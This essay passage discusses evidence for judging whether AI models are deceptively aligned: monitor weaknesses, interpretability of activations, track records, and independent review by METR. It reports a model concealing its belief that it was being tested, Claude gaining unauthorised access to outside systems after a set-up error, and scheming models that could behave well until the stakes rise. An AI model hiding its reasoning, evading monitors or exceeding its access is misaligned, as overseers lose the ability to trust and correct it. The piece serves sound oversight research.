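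Hiding the author's identity from the monitor should help, since the preference in Lee's simulations disappeared when the group names were removed. It won't help if the monitor can recognise the author's style. Overseers can also use monitors from several developers and plant known examples of misconduct to find out how many each monitor misses. When Claude reviewed those 9.2 million transcripts, it found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but it could still have missed others that look different.

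Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude would presumably approve if it were aligned and the assessment were sound, but it would probably also approve if it were deceptive, so its approval should count for little. A specific criticism would be more useful, because people could check it whatever Claude's aims were.

### Reading a model's internal activity

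As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn these numbers into readable text. One copy of the model being studied learns to describe a list of activations in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original numbers, the more information the description must have carried.

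Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An overseer who looked only at the model's manner or its written reasoning would have missed them. However, the training rewards descriptions for helping to reconstruct the numbers, and doesn't directly reward them for being true or even readable. A fluent description could therefore be wrong, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

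A test result that shows nothing suspicious is harder to interpret. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that an internal test raises an alarm for 80% of deceptive models and 1% of aligned ones. An alarm raises the chance of deception to 90%, and the lack of an alarm lowers it to 2.2%. If the test catches only 20% of deceptive models, the lack of an alarm lowers the chance to 8.2%.

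Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth, because researchers have to practise on models they have deliberately made misaligned. In one such exercise, AI agents that used the text descriptions investigated a misaligned model more successfully than agents with other tools. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, since the probe that Wen and colleagues tested caught only planted deception.

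*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. The team's earlier goal, a full account of the mechanisms inside models, has proved difficult, and models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by turning internal activity into text, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary defence.

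The July incident shows that a detection method helps only if someone uses it. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for signs that anyone had examined the model's internal activity, and found none. METR could not question the main model involved. Simpler methods were not running either. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, fixing the lack of monitoring was more urgent than adding more advanced tools.

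The tools might not have been ready for such a case anyway. The Google DeepMind team wrote in 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over long periods in complicated environments.

### Track record

A model's past conduct is harder to forge than its manner, because behaving well means giving up whatever misconduct would have gained. This holds only if the model had real opportunities to misbehave, and Anthropic's searches of its transcripts show how much that matters. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. The scan had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. A later search of 481 million transcripts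 re-identified these four incidents and found no others as severe, a rate of one per 120 million.

The second figure looks far more reassuring, but most of the added transcripts probably gave Claude no comparable opportunity to act dishonestly, so they are weak evidence of its honesty.

These incidents are also weak evidence about deceptive alignment. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Claude may have broken into real systems while treating them as part of the exercise. That is a serious failure, but a model with no hidden aims could fail in the same way.

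Even a perfect record under real conditions is limited evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a scheming model could behave well until the stakes were high enough. The record is better evidence of how the model will act in situations like those it has already faced than of what it will do with its first chance to gain lasting control. Developers can narrow the gap between those situations by extending the model's access slowly and checking its work at each stage, as a group might with a newcomer.

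### Outside review

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to judge it leniently, so reviewers without that incentive can add information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The three reviewers, who work with METR, thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models.

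Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic can recognise a deceptive model, and it will become less reassuring as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

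The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions. For an earlier review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work, METR (2026) also received an unredacted report. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find gaps in its argument but not evidence that the company never collected.

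Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would bar many people with such ties from an audit. Shared background could lead a reviewer to trust a developer for the same reasons people trust fellow members of a church. These ties are a reason to want evidence that other people can examine, but they don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and its review was not flattering.

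Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants reviewers to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge both the AI companies and the reviewers. She also thinks it is too early to talk mainly of auditing, because companies' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. Publishing more would make those claims easier to test, but companies may want to keep their methods from competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.
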